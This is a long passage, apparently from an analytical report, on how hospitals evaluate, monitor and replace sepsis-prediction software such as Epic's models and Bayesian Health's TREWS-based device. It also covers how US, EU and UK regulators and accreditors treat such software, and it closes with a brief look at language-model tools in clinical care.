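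Many causes of dataset shift are administrative. Finlayson lists software updates that change how the record defines a variable, new diagnosis codes, new payment incentives, competing definitions of sepsis, and changes in when doctors use standard sets of orders. The last matters especially for v1. If a hospital added antibiotics to its standard orders for pneumonia, v1's scores for pneumonia patients would rise that day, even though the patients were no sicker.

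A model can still work well when conditions change. Valan and colleagues tested Duke University's Sepsis Watch on 205,005 emergency visits from 2020 and 2021, and its AUROC was still above 0.9 at every site. Emergency departments are an easier setting than wards, and a high AUROC doesn't rule out a jump in the number of alerts. When its patients change, a hospital can't assume either that a model has failed or that it still works.

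### Who has replaced their tools, and on what evidence

Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using v2 in August 2025, three years after its release, and that more than 100 organizations were still running v1. These figures don't show which version covers more patients, because they include no hospital count for v1.

A hospital switching from v1 to v2 needs to choose a new alert threshold, because the two versions' scores aren't comparable. Hospitals typically set v1 to alert at a score of 5 to 8, while the v2 threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37. A hospital that moved to v2 and kept its old threshold of 6 could expect far too many alerts.

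The four health systems in that study switched from v1 to v2 between August 2023 and November 2024, after tuning v2 locally. The published comparison with v1 covers patients treated after the switch, so although it supports the decision, it can't have been the reason for it.

Much of the other evidence on replacements comes from press reports and companies. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* (2026) reports that Epic's original model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. The passage names no hospital, so it can't show how many turned the alerts off or whether they had tested the model first.

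Cleveland Clinic moved to Bayesian Health's platform, which is based on the Johns Hopkins model TREWS. It first piloted the platform with more than 3,330 patients at Fairview Hospital, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cleveland Clinic to expand AI sepsis detection* (2025). By September 2025, 13 of its hospitals were using the platform, and the rest of its hospitals in Ohio and Florida were due to follow that year. Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced that false alerts fell tenfold, 46% more cases were identified, and seven times as many cases had an alert before antibiotics.

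These multiples would be more informative with the underlying counts. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. If the new tool at Fairview did equally well, it produced 62 false alerts for every 38 true ones, and the old tool would have produced about 26 true alerts and 620 false ones for the same patients, a PPV of 4%. The new tool may be very good, but almost any tool would compare well with one that imprecise, and the announcement compares it only with "legacy tools".

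MedCity News (2026) lists the University of Rochester and MemorialCare among Bayesian's other customers. Yale New Haven Health instead chose a replacement that predicts general deterioration. According to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap*, it compared six such scores and then adopted eCART. About two in five of the events these scores predict are due to sepsis. Comparing several tools on the same patients is the right way to choose, but this account of the results comes from AgileMD, which supplies eCART.

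Some hospitals have replaced simple scores with Epic's model. Epic says in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* (Healthcare IT News) that its model produced 19% fewer alerts at UCHealth in Colorado than an older early warning score. That helps staff only if the model still catches as many sepsis cases, and a hospital could get the same reduction by raising the old score's threshold.

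### From silent mode to a rule for stopping

Together, MetroHealth in Cleveland and Duke University Hospital took most of the steps a careful hospital would take. The first is to run the tool in silent mode, so that the hospital can compare its scores with patients' outcomes before any alert changes their care. MetroHealth ran v1 this way for nine months.

Other hospitals have used shorter tests. *Evaluation of a Sepsis Alert System at a Veterans Affairs Medical Center* (Roberts, Akbar and colleagues, 2024) used one month of alerts to evaluate a SIRS-based rule before the hospital put it into practice.

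Hospitals that see fewer sepsis cases need longer silent tests. With 100 cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If sepsis occurs in 3% of visits, collecting 100 cases takes about 3,300 visits. That is just over two months at a hospital with 50 visits a day, and almost a year at one with ten.

It is best to test a model silently before the first launch. Wong and colleagues wanted to test v1 and v2 silently side by side, but the four health systems had come to depend on the alerts and couldn't turn them off. A hospital in that position can still run a new model silently while the old one keeps sending alerts.

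If the model allows local tuning, the hospital should tune it on older records and test it on newer ones. Testing it on the patients it was tuned on would make it look better than it is.

Choosing the alert threshold is partly a staffing decision. At the rate v2 flagged patients at Tufts Medicine with a threshold of 25, a hospital with 100 visits a day would have 14 patients to check. At ten minutes each, the checks would take more than two hours of staff time a day. If staff don't have that time, the hospital can raise the threshold and miss more cases, or pay for more staff.

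MetroHealth also looked at what would happen after an alert. According to its slides, published by the Ohio Hospital Association (2024), before the launch the hospital had no standard team response to sepsis, staff did not always know which patients to prioritize, and they rarely used the standard set of sepsis orders. Under those conditions, an alert could easily have achieved nothing. MetroHealth launched it as a trial, in the emergency department only, to find out whether it changed care, which few other hospitals have done.

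Duke's earlier rule-based score produced repeated alerts that no one was clearly responsible for. *Duke Health Squeaky Clean Data Strategy That Prevents Sepsis*, a trade publication, reports that the score fired 447 times a day for an average of 42 patients, or almost 11 alerts per patient. Some patients set off more than 100 in a day.

Duke involved frontline staff in designing Sepsis Watch and made its rapid response nurses responsible for the alerts. According to Duke Health, once a doctor decides to treat, the software starts timers for the tests and treatments due within three and six hours, and the nurses follow up on them. The team also kept changing the tool after launch, for instance by removing the "snooze" feature.

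Someone also has to be responsible for the model's accuracy, and the nurses who answer alerts are not in a position to do that. At Michigan, the AI committee had this responsibility and the authority to turn the alerts off. Finlayson recommends that such committees make it easy for clinicians to report problems and tell them what happened to each report. Michigan's pause depended on nurses' complaints, and nurses who never hear back will probably stop reporting problems.

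Complaints tend to arrive late, however, so the committee needs routine checks too. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* discusses control charts, which manufacturers developed to spot when a process drifts outside its normal range. The 24-hospital data show how one could have helped. In the nine weeks up to and including the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. It reached 10.6% one week later and 15% the week after that, at least a week before Michigan paused its alerts. (A single hospital's figures would be noisier than these pooled ones.)

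A chart of total alerts would not have shown the first sign, because the total fell slightly that week as hospitals emptied. The share of patients with an alert is the better measure, and it is available the same day, whereas a hospital may have to wait days to learn who had sepsis. A sudden change in that share is a reason for the committee to check the model, though it doesn't prove that the model is wrong.

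Finally, the hospital needs a rule for when to stop the alerts, preferably written in advance. The rule might require a review within two days if the share of flagged patients rises by half, and a pause if reviewers find that fewer than one alert in 15 is correct. These numbers are examples, and the right ones depend on staffing. The rule should also specify who can pause the alerts at night or on a weekend, how staff should screen patients in the meantime, and what evidence would justify turning the alerts back on. Without a test for restarting, a hospital could restart the same model only because the emergency has passed.

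### Why a live model is hard to judge

In silent mode, a hospital can compare the model's scores with what happened to patients. Once staff respond to the alerts, their actions change patients' outcomes, so the comparison can make the model look more or less accurate than it is.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis if there were no alert. The model flags 150 patients, including 30 of the 50, so its true sensitivity is 60% and its true PPV is 20%.

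Once the alerts go live, doctors give early antibiotics to some flagged patients, and in 10 of the 30 the infection clears before any organ fails. These 10 never meet the criteria for sepsis, so their alerts count as false in the hospital's data, and the model's measured performance falls even though the alerts worked as intended.

The opposite can happen among the 120 flagged patients who would not have developed sepsis. Suppose 15 of them have a virus and poor kidney function caused by dehydration. The alert leads doctors to order cultures and antibiotics as a precaution, although nobody would otherwise have suspected a bacterial infection. These patients now meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, which infer infection from those orders, so the alert appears to have predicted sepsis.

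| | Recorded sepsis cases | Flagged cases | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on care | 50 | 30 | 60% | 20% |
| Alerts prevent 10 cases | 40 | 20 | 50% | 13% |
| Alerts add 15 cases to the records | 65 | 45 | 69% | 30% |
| Both | 55 | 35 | 64% | 23% |

The last row is the most troublesome. The alerts prevented 10 cases of sepsis and led to 15 courses of unnecessary antibiotics, but the hospital would conclude that nothing had changed because the figures look close to those from the silent test.

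Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the first effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. They assumed that a published model's alerts led to more treatment and that some of this treatment worked. The more often the treatment worked, the lower the model's measured accuracy fell, even though its predictions stayed the same. A hospital that relied on measured accuracy alone might retrain or abandon a model that was helping its patients.

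The most reliable remedy is to hide the alert for a random sample of patients, much as MetroHealth did in its trial. This deals with both effects, because a hidden alert cannot prevent a case or prompt a culture. Measuring a PPV of about 15% to within 5 percentage points requires about 200 flagged patients whose alerts are hidden. A hospital that flags 14 patients a day and hides one alert in ten would reach that number in about five months.

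Hiding a small share of sepsis alerts for a limited time seems defensible, especially after a major update, if staff continue to watch the affected patients as usual. Ansari and colleagues object that withholding alerts becomes unethical once they are part of standard care. This objection is strong for tools that clearly save lives, but there is still little evidence that sepsis alerts do.

Feng (2022) warns that monitoring a model only on untreated patients, whose outcomes treatment can't have changed, can set off false alarms about the model. This is because untreated patients disproportionately have low predicted risk. In the example, if doctors treated 60 of the 150 flagged patients, including 27 of the 30 who would have developed sepsis, only 3 of the remaining 90 would develop it, and the model's PPV would appear to be about 3%.

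If hospitals track deaths or other outcomes instead, they can't tell from those alone why outcomes haven't improved. The model may be inaccurate, staff may be ignoring it, or the treatment may not help. Adding treatment as a model input can make matters worse, because the model may learn that treated patients are at high risk, as v1 apparently did with antibiotic orders.

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many cases the alerts prevented and adding them back. For the first effect, their equations amount to this:

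corrected PPV = (flagged cases + prevented cases) / flagged patients

corrected sensitivity = 1 − unflagged cases / (recorded cases + prevented cases)

The number of prevented cases is the number of additional patients treated after the launch multiplied by the average amount treatment lowers their risk. If 40 more patients were treated early and this lowered their risk by an average of 25 percentage points, the alerts prevented 10 cases. The corrected PPV is (20 + 10)/150 = 20%, and the corrected sensitivity is 1 − 20/50 = 60%. Both match the true values.

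The method worked well in the simulations, but it isn't ready to be used for sepsis prediction. It assumes one prediction per patient, but Epic's models make one every 15 minutes. It also requires a good estimate of how much early treatment helps, and sepsis researchers disagree about that. If the hospital assumed a reduction of 10 points instead of 25, it would add back only 4 cases and get a PPV of 16%. The method also can't easily handle the second effect, because antibiotics are part of the definition of Sepsis-3, so treatment would seem to cause sepsis in the data.

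To detect the second effect, a hospital can check whether recorded sepsis rises after the launch. Wong and colleagues did this for v2 and found no significant change. But in the example, the rate rises only from 5% to 5.5% when both effects operate, which would be easy to miss. Doctors can also review a random sample of flagged patients and judge whether each had a bacterial infection when the alert fired. They could catch most of the 15 added cases, though they could not tell which of the others would have become septic without treatment.

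Retraining doesn't avoid the problem, because data from patients whose care a model has influenced may be unsuitable for training later models, according to simulations described in IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* All four health systems in the v2 study had used v1's alerts before they switched. If they tuned v2 on records from those years, some of those records reflect care that v1 had influenced.

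### How many hospitals check their models

The main national evidence comes from a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, which Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analyzed in a 2025 paper. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that did, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Nearly four in five used models from the company that supplied their records system.

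Hospitals that built their own models tested them more often, as did those with higher profit margins and those that belonged to a larger health system. Rural and less wealthy hospitals buy products "off the shelf" that developers may have designed for very different patients, Nong said in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025). These hospitals are the least able to test a model locally, even though they have the most reason to. The researchers suggest that hospitals skip testing because of the cost, a lack of technical skills or financial incentives, or a belief that nobody requires it (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*).

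ONC's more recent figures are higher, but they include hospitals that checked only a few of their models. In 2024, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% monitored it after launch. The share that checked all or most of their models rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024 for accuracy, and from 44% to 57% for bias. These 2023 figures are close to Nong's, so the real improvement is probably 8 to 13 percentage points, which is still a lot for one year.

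The surveys cover all kinds of predictive models, including those for billing and scheduling, so they can't show how many hospitals have tested a sepsis model. They also rely on self-reports, and a hospital could truthfully report that it had evaluated v1 for accuracy even if it had calculated the AUROC from scores produced after treatment began.

In 2024, 74% of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. The most common were dedicated committees (66%) and department leaders (60%). Several groups may catch more problems than one, but each can assume that another is checking.

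When a hospital finds a fault, other hospitals may not hear of it. Price notes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that health systems have no obvious way to share such problems more broadly. Michigan paused v1's alerts in April 2020, but the letter describing the decision appeared in July 2021, and the count of alerts at the 24 hospitals came out four months later.

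## What do regulators and accreditors require of sepsis software?

Neither version of Epic's sepsis model has clearance from the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States. Hundreds of hospitals were still able to use them, partly because a 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support software from device regulation and the FDA took almost six years to publish its final interpretation of that exemption. Since 2022 the FDA has considered software that sends sepsis alerts a device. It has authorized two sepsis products and has announced no enforcement action over those that hospitals use without authorization.

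### The exemption for decision support

Software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In December 2016, Congress took some decision support out of that definition through the 21st Century Cures Act. The agency's current guidance on the exemption, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out four criteria, and software has to meet all of them:

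1. It does not acquire or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets those professionals review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

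A company whose product qualifies can sell it without showing the FDA any evidence that it works.

In 2018, a vendor could argue that a model like Epic's first version (v1) met all four criteria, because it used data already in the patient's record and left the decision to a nurse or doctor. The argument was weakest on the fourth criterion. Administrators could look up v1's formula, but nurses in Chicago struggled to explain why an alert had fired, so they could hardly have reviewed its basis. When Epic released v1, the FDA had published only a draft of its interpretation of the criteria.

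### The 2022 position and its enforcement

The FDA issued its final guidance in September 2022, a month after Epic released the second version (v2) of its sepsis model to customers. The guidance's examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts staff. The FDA also interpreted the third criterion as excluding any software meant to support time-critical decisions.

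Christina Silcox, a health policy researcher at Duke University, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had in effect said a sepsis risk score is a medical device. Some developers had thought their software might not count as one because it predicted sepsis rather than diagnosing it. Epic's tool was not FDA cleared, according to the same article.

FDA guidance isn't binding, so to stop a company from supplying an uncleared model, the agency would have to act against it under the statute, for instance by sending a warning letter. The FDA has announced no such step over Epic's models, and hospitals have continued to adopt v2.

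The agency may have held back for a practical reason. Until April 2026, it had cleared no continuous sepsis alert for hospitals to switch to, so forcing them to turn theirs off would have left many with only simple rules. But the lack of enforcement also disadvantaged competitors that followed the law. They had to pay for a clinical study and wait for a clearance decision, while Epic gave its customers an uncleared model for free.

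### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation generally failed the third criterion, because the agency wanted clinicians to see a range of options. The FDA (2026) now intends not to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

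Sepsis alerts remain devices despite this change. The guidance's examples of devices still include software that detects "a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis" and notifies a professional. The stated reason is that such an alarm provides a specific diagnostic output or directive and supports time-critical decisions.

Other examples show how much the time frame matters:

| Software function | FDA's treatment |
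|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Not enforced |
| Does the same for the next 24 hours | Device |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Not enforced |
| Predicts death in the hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | Device |
| Analyzes hourly pulse and oxygen readings from the record and alerts staff to deterioration | Device |

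The FDA no longer lists time-critical use as a separate reason for failing the third criterion, but it kept the restriction under the fourth because a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check how the software reached its recommendation. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure.

This move confused some readers. National Law Review noted that the January 6 version had dropped most of the time-critical language from the third criterion but left it in at least one place, possibly by mistake. It probably was, because the January 29 reissue deleted a reference to time-critical decisions to match the earlier update. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues that many people wrongly took the deletion to mean that time-critical software could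 escape regulation, citing the 24-hour cardiovascular example.

Lawyers disagree about how far the revision relaxed the rules. McDermott Will & Schulte describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without review (*FDA loosens the reins*, 2026). Covington sees no fundamental shift toward deregulation (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026), and Cooley calls the updates incremental (*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger consider the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without asking for public comment (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026).

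The revision matters a lot for a tool that recommends one antibiotic or one diagnosis when the decision isn't urgent, but hardly at all for a sepsis alert. A vendor might argue that a sepsis score shown on a patient list, with no alarm, falls outside the FDA's example. That argument would be hard to defend for a score that predicts risk over the next few hours, given how the agency treats 24-hour predictions.

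### The device class for sepsis software

The FDA created a legal category for sepsis software on April 2, 2024, when it authorized Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. No similar device was legally on the market, so Prenosis used the De Novo route, in which the agency reviews a new type of device and writes rules for later ones. The category, 21 CFR 880.6316, covers software that uses "advanced algorithms" to help predict or diagnose sepsis. It is class II, the middle of three risk classes, and each new product needs FDA clearance before sale.

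In its order, the FDA (2024) attached seven "special controls" to the class. Manufacturers must:

- test the software on representative patients who were not in its training data, against a clinically justified standard for who had sepsis, and report results for each site and demographic group
- test how it copes with altered and missing inputs
- verify the software and analyze its hazards
- show that the intended users can use it safely and interpret its results
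- display the information users need to interpret each result
- describe the development data, the test results and the known weak points in the labeling
- monitor performance after launch, look for the causes of any change, and tell users how well the device currently performs

These controls would have required Epic to justify v1's use of billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and the agency would have reviewed that justification. The last control also makes the vendor responsible for noticing when a model gets worse, which Epic did not have to do.

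The controls don't set a minimum accuracy or require evidence that patients do better. They also don't require a manufacturer to report how accurate predictions were when made before clinicians began ordering tests and treatment, a measure on which v1 failed at Michigan. An FDA reviewer could ask for that analysis, but the rule doesn't mention it.

Unlike Epic's alerts, ImmunoScore runs when a doctor orders it, like a laboratory test, for a patient who is already having a blood culture taken because of suspected sepsis. It uses up to 22 inputs, including procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, two blood markers that hospitals don't routinely measure. If any of the 12 required inputs is still missing after three and a half hours, it gives no result. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, specifies that the product is not for continuous monitoring or alerts.

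Prenosis validated it on 746 patients at three hospitals that had contributed no training data. Three doctors reviewed each record to decide whether the patient had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.86), above the company's goal of 0.75. The results by risk band cover 698 of the patients:

| Risk band | Patients | With sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 7 (3%) |
| Medium | 157 | 20 (13%) |
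| High | 276 | 101 (37%) |
| Very high | 33 | 23 (70%) |

If a hospital treated the top two bands as positive, these counts would give a sensitivity of 82%, a specificity of 66% and a PPV of 40%. That PPV is far higher than Epic's mainly because 22% of these patients had sepsis.

The FDA was concerned about the seven patients with sepsis whom the software had rated low risk, since a low rating could delay treatment. It asked what had happened to them. None died in the hospital, though one went to intensive care within 24 hours. The agency also noted that the reviewing doctors worked at the hospitals where the patients had been treated, which could bias their judgment. Doctors from other hospitals then reviewed 70 of the cases and agreed with the original decision in 68.

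### How the Bayesian Health device was cleared

The FDA cleared its first continuous sepsis alert, the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, on April 30, 2026. The device is part of the TREWS platform, according to Medical Device Network. It monitors every adult in the emergency department or the hospital and displays a "Sepsis Risk High" flag in the record. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry shows that the agency received the application on March 6, 2025, so the decision took almost 14 months.

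The company's summary, published by the FDA (2026), describes a study of 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. A computer first ruled out encounters with no sign of infection and organ dysfunction. Doctors then reviewed the rest and decided which patients had sepsis and when it began. They also checked a sample of the encounters the computer had ruled out.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
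| Flagged | 185 | 784 | 969 |
| Not flagged | 48 | 6,715 | 6,763 |
| Total | 233 | 7,499 | 7,732 |

The device flagged 79.4% of septic encounters (95% confidence interval 74.2% to 84.6%) and left 89.5% of the others unflagged (88.8% to 90.2%). About 19% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis, calculated from the counts. A patient can be flagged more than once, and only 221 of the 1,895 flags (11.7%) were correct, so staff would check between eight and nine flags on average for each correct one.

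Before the study, Bayesian Health set a target that the lower end of the confidence interval exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. The device easily met the target for specificity but missed it for sensitivity. It flagged 185 of the 233 sepsis cases and would have needed to flag about 198 to pass.

The FDA cleared it anyway, based on the "totality" of its performance, including the accuracy of individual flags. The miss alone is not alarming, because a true figure of 79% would be little worse for patients than one of 81%. But companies set targets in advance so that nobody can redefine success after seeing the results, and the summary gives no advance target for the accuracy of individual flags, which helped make up for the miss.

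A bigger problem is that the study counted a septic encounter as detected if a flag appeared up to 24 hours before or after onset. Suppose a doctor orders antibiotics at 11:00, sepsis begins at noon, and the flag appears at 20:00. The study would count this as a success, even though the doctor had ordered treatment nine hours before the flag.

The summary doesn't report how many of the Bayesian Health device's flags came before onset or before treatment. The device uses medications, procedures and consult orders as inputs, so its flags could partly reflect what doctors already suspect, as v1's scores did. v2 also uses medications, but it kept most of its accuracy when researchers excluded scores from after treatment began. The published data on the Bayesian Health device don't allow the same check.

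### What substantial equivalence means

Under the 510(k) process, the FDA clears a device by comparing it with one already legally on the market, called the predicate, rather than by judging its effectiveness in absolute terms. The company must show that the two are "substantially equivalent," which requires that they have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and the data must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

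Bayesian Health named ImmunoScore as its predicate. Both use machine learning to help clinicians assess the risk of sepsis within 24 hours, but otherwise they have little in common:

| | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health device |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults having a blood culture for suspected sepsis | All adults in the emergency department or hospital |
| When it runs | Once, when ordered | Throughout the stay, within an hour of new data |
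| Inputs | Up to 22 | 115 |
| Output | A score and one of four risk bands | A flag |
| Sepsis rate in the study | 22% | 3% |

The FDA accepted that these differences did not raise new questions. That is debatable, because an unrequested flag on one patient in eight can cause alert fatigue, unlike a test that a doctor orders.

The agency's comparison of accuracy is easier to defend. It reasoned that the Bayesian Health device had a lower PPV because far fewer of its patients had sepsis. Converting the figures to odds supports this. A Bayesian Health flag at some point in a stay multiplies the odds of sepsis by about 7.6, compared with 2.1 for ImmunoScore's "high" band and 8.3 for "very high". (ImmunoScore has the harder job, because all of its patients already look as if they might have sepsis.)

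The clearance could also make approval easier for other companies. The next company to make a continuous alert can name this device as its predicate, and so compare its own product with one that missed its target.

### The company's claims and the FDA's figures

CIDRAP reported that company officials described the product as the first FDA-cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The clearance covers patients not yet suspected of having sepsis, but the published study doesn't show how often the device flagged patients before clinicians suspected sepsis. Neri Cohen, who heads Bayesian Health's clinical enterprise, said in the same announcement that "missing a single case is catastrophic". The device failed to flag 48 of the 233 septic encounters within the 24-hour window.

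The FDA's figures also look worse than earlier ones for TREWS. At five Johns Hopkins hospitals, clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, compared with 11.7% of flags or 19% of flagged encounters in the FDA study. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 38% excludes alerts that nobody evaluated. It also reflects the judgment of bedside clinicians who had just read the alert, whereas doctors in the FDA study reviewed the whole record afterward.

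The software may also have changed. TREWS flagged under 7% of encounters at Johns Hopkins, while the cleared device flagged at least 12.5% in the FDA study. The clearance therefore doesn't confirm the accuracy that clinicians reported at Johns Hopkins, nor do their reports make up for the missed target.

The new data also make Cleveland Clinic's reported tenfold drop in false alerts harder to believe. At the accuracy found in the FDA study, fewer than 2% of the old tool's alerts would have been correct, unless the hospital counted alerts differently.

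The FDA's summary does not cover deaths. The company can cite the Johns Hopkins study that linked prompt confirmation of alerts to lower mortality, but the FDA did not clear the device for reducing mortality.

### Medicare's payment, and why Epic may not apply

Medicare granted the device an add-on payment, as Bayesian Health (2026) announced in September. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, hospitals can receive up to $61.84 on top of the usual payment for each patient they use it on, according to the Healthcare Financial Management Association's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026). Medicare normally caps such payments at 65% of a technology's cost, which implies the device costs about $95 per patient.

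The payment is not evidence that the device improves care, because Medicare waived its usual requirement of a substantial clinical improvement for products that the FDA had designated as "breakthrough" devices. Some commenters raised concerns about the device's performance, and others argued that hospitals should treat such software as an ordinary operating cost. Medicare replied that no proof of improvement was required. The device did need FDA authorization by May 1, 2026, and the FDA cleared it one day before that deadline.

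Medicare is abolishing the waiver, starting with applications for 2028, so later products will face a harder test, as the American College of Cardiology reports in *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026). The College had objected, but the change seems right for sepsis software. There is still little evidence that alerts help patients, and a vendor that wants extra money should have to add to it.

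Epic has no FDA-cleared sepsis model. *FDA Product Code SAK*, a third-party copy of the agency's data from May 2026, lists two products under that code, from Prenosis and Bayesian Health. The FDA doesn't disclose pending applications, so whether Epic has applied is not public.

Epic has little commercial reason to apply for FDA clearance while the agency takes no action on its models. An add-on payment wouldn't help, because the software costs hospitals nothing extra. v2 would also be difficult to clear, because each hospital can retrain it. The FDA can approve planned changes in advance, but Epic would have to specify how hospitals retrain the model and how they check the result. That requirement would be useful, because nobody now has to confirm that a hospital's retrained version works before its alerts go live.

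### What accreditors ask of hospitals

The FDA regulates products and their makers but does little to control how a hospital chooses an alert threshold or responds to an alert. Accreditors could fill some of that gap. The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, inspects them against standards on matters such as infection control and staffing, and many hospitals rely on its accreditation to qualify for Medicare.

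In September 2025 the commission published guidance on the responsible use of AI, written with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and other organizations. The guidance covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety incidents, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training.

Under the guidance, a hospital using a sepsis model would put named people in charge of it, ask the vendor how it was tested and on whom, check that it suits local patients, and keep monitoring it after launch. The guidance also encourages hospitals to report AI safety problems confidentially to outside bodies that can share the lessons. With such reporting, other hospitals might have learned of Michigan's 2020 pause much sooner.

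The guidance is voluntary and is not an accreditation standard, so a hospital can ignore it and keep its accreditation. It sets no minimum accuracy and requires no particular method of testing.

A 2024 federal rule on discrimination in health care, issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Because the rule concerns unequal treatment, a hospital would not violate it by using a sepsis model that was equally inaccurate for all patients.

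### How European and British law would treat the same software

The European Union has no equivalent of the Cures Act exemption. Its Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or prognosis, so it would apply to a sepsis score even if the score only makes predictions and a doctor can review its basis. Epic's models would need a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements.

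The regulation classifies decision software by the harm a wrong decision could do. The default is class IIa, but software belongs in class IIb if the harm could be a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if it could be death or irreversible damage. Under official guidance, the class also depends on how directly the software determines treatment. On that basis, a sepsis alert probably belongs in class IIb, though a strict reader could argue for class III. In every class from IIa up, an independent organization called a notified body must check the manufacturer's evidence before sale, and the manufacturer must keep collecting data afterwards.

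Hospitals that build their own tools can use them without a CE mark if they don't pass them to another organization and can show that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. A European counterpart of Duke's Sepsis Watch might qualify at first, but the justification would weaken as commercial products appeared.

The EU's AI Act also treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs a notified body's review, as a sepsis alert would. Manufacturers will have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Hospitals' duties will include assigning trained people to oversee the system, monitoring how it works, and telling the manufacturer about risks. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties by up to a year, and in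 December it proposed medical device reforms that would ease the classification of some software.

Britain left the EU before the newer device regulation took effect, so Great Britain still uses rules based on older European law, while Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. A sepsis alert would very likely count as a device in Great Britain too, but its class would depend more on what the manufacturer claims for it. Under the older rules, manufacturers have placed a lot of software in class I, where they certify their own products. Great Britain also accepts many devices with a CE mark. It has no general AI law, but since June 2025 device manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor their products and report serious incidents.

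England regulates the hospital's side more directly than the United States does. National clinical safety standards apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device. The supplier and the organization that deploys the software must each analyze what could go wrong, under the supervision of a qualified clinician. An NHS hospital that installed v1 would have had to record hazards such as missed cases and excessive alerts, and decide how to control them, before using the model. The standards don't specify how accurate a model must be, and a hospital could formally meet them without testing the model on its own patients.

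## Which lessons apply to more capable clinical AI, and what should its oversight require?

Hospitals and clinics now use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read patients' notes, suggest diagnoses and draft documents. These systems are far more capable than a sepsis score, but most problems with sepsis alerts had causes besides weak predictions: how vendors defined a correct answer, how hospitals tested the software and what staff did with its output. Early trials of language models have run into problems with all three.

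### From scores to assistants and agents

The American Medical Association's 2026 survey found that 81% of physicians had adopted AI, according to Garewal's *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (2026).

AI scribes, which are widely used, listen to a visit and draft the doctor's note. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) describes a trial that compared two scribes with usual note-taking. Both scribes improved some measures of burnout but continued to make clinically significant errors.

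Other tools answer questions about a patient's record. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes one that a European university hospital built into Epic's software. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, 1,028 staff used it for 14,910 conversations over five months, mostly to find information and get help with documentation.

Some systems talk to patients directly. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 adults chatted with Google's AMIE system before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took their medical histories and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinicians. Safety supervisors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it can show that using AMIE this way is feasible, but not that it improves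 care.

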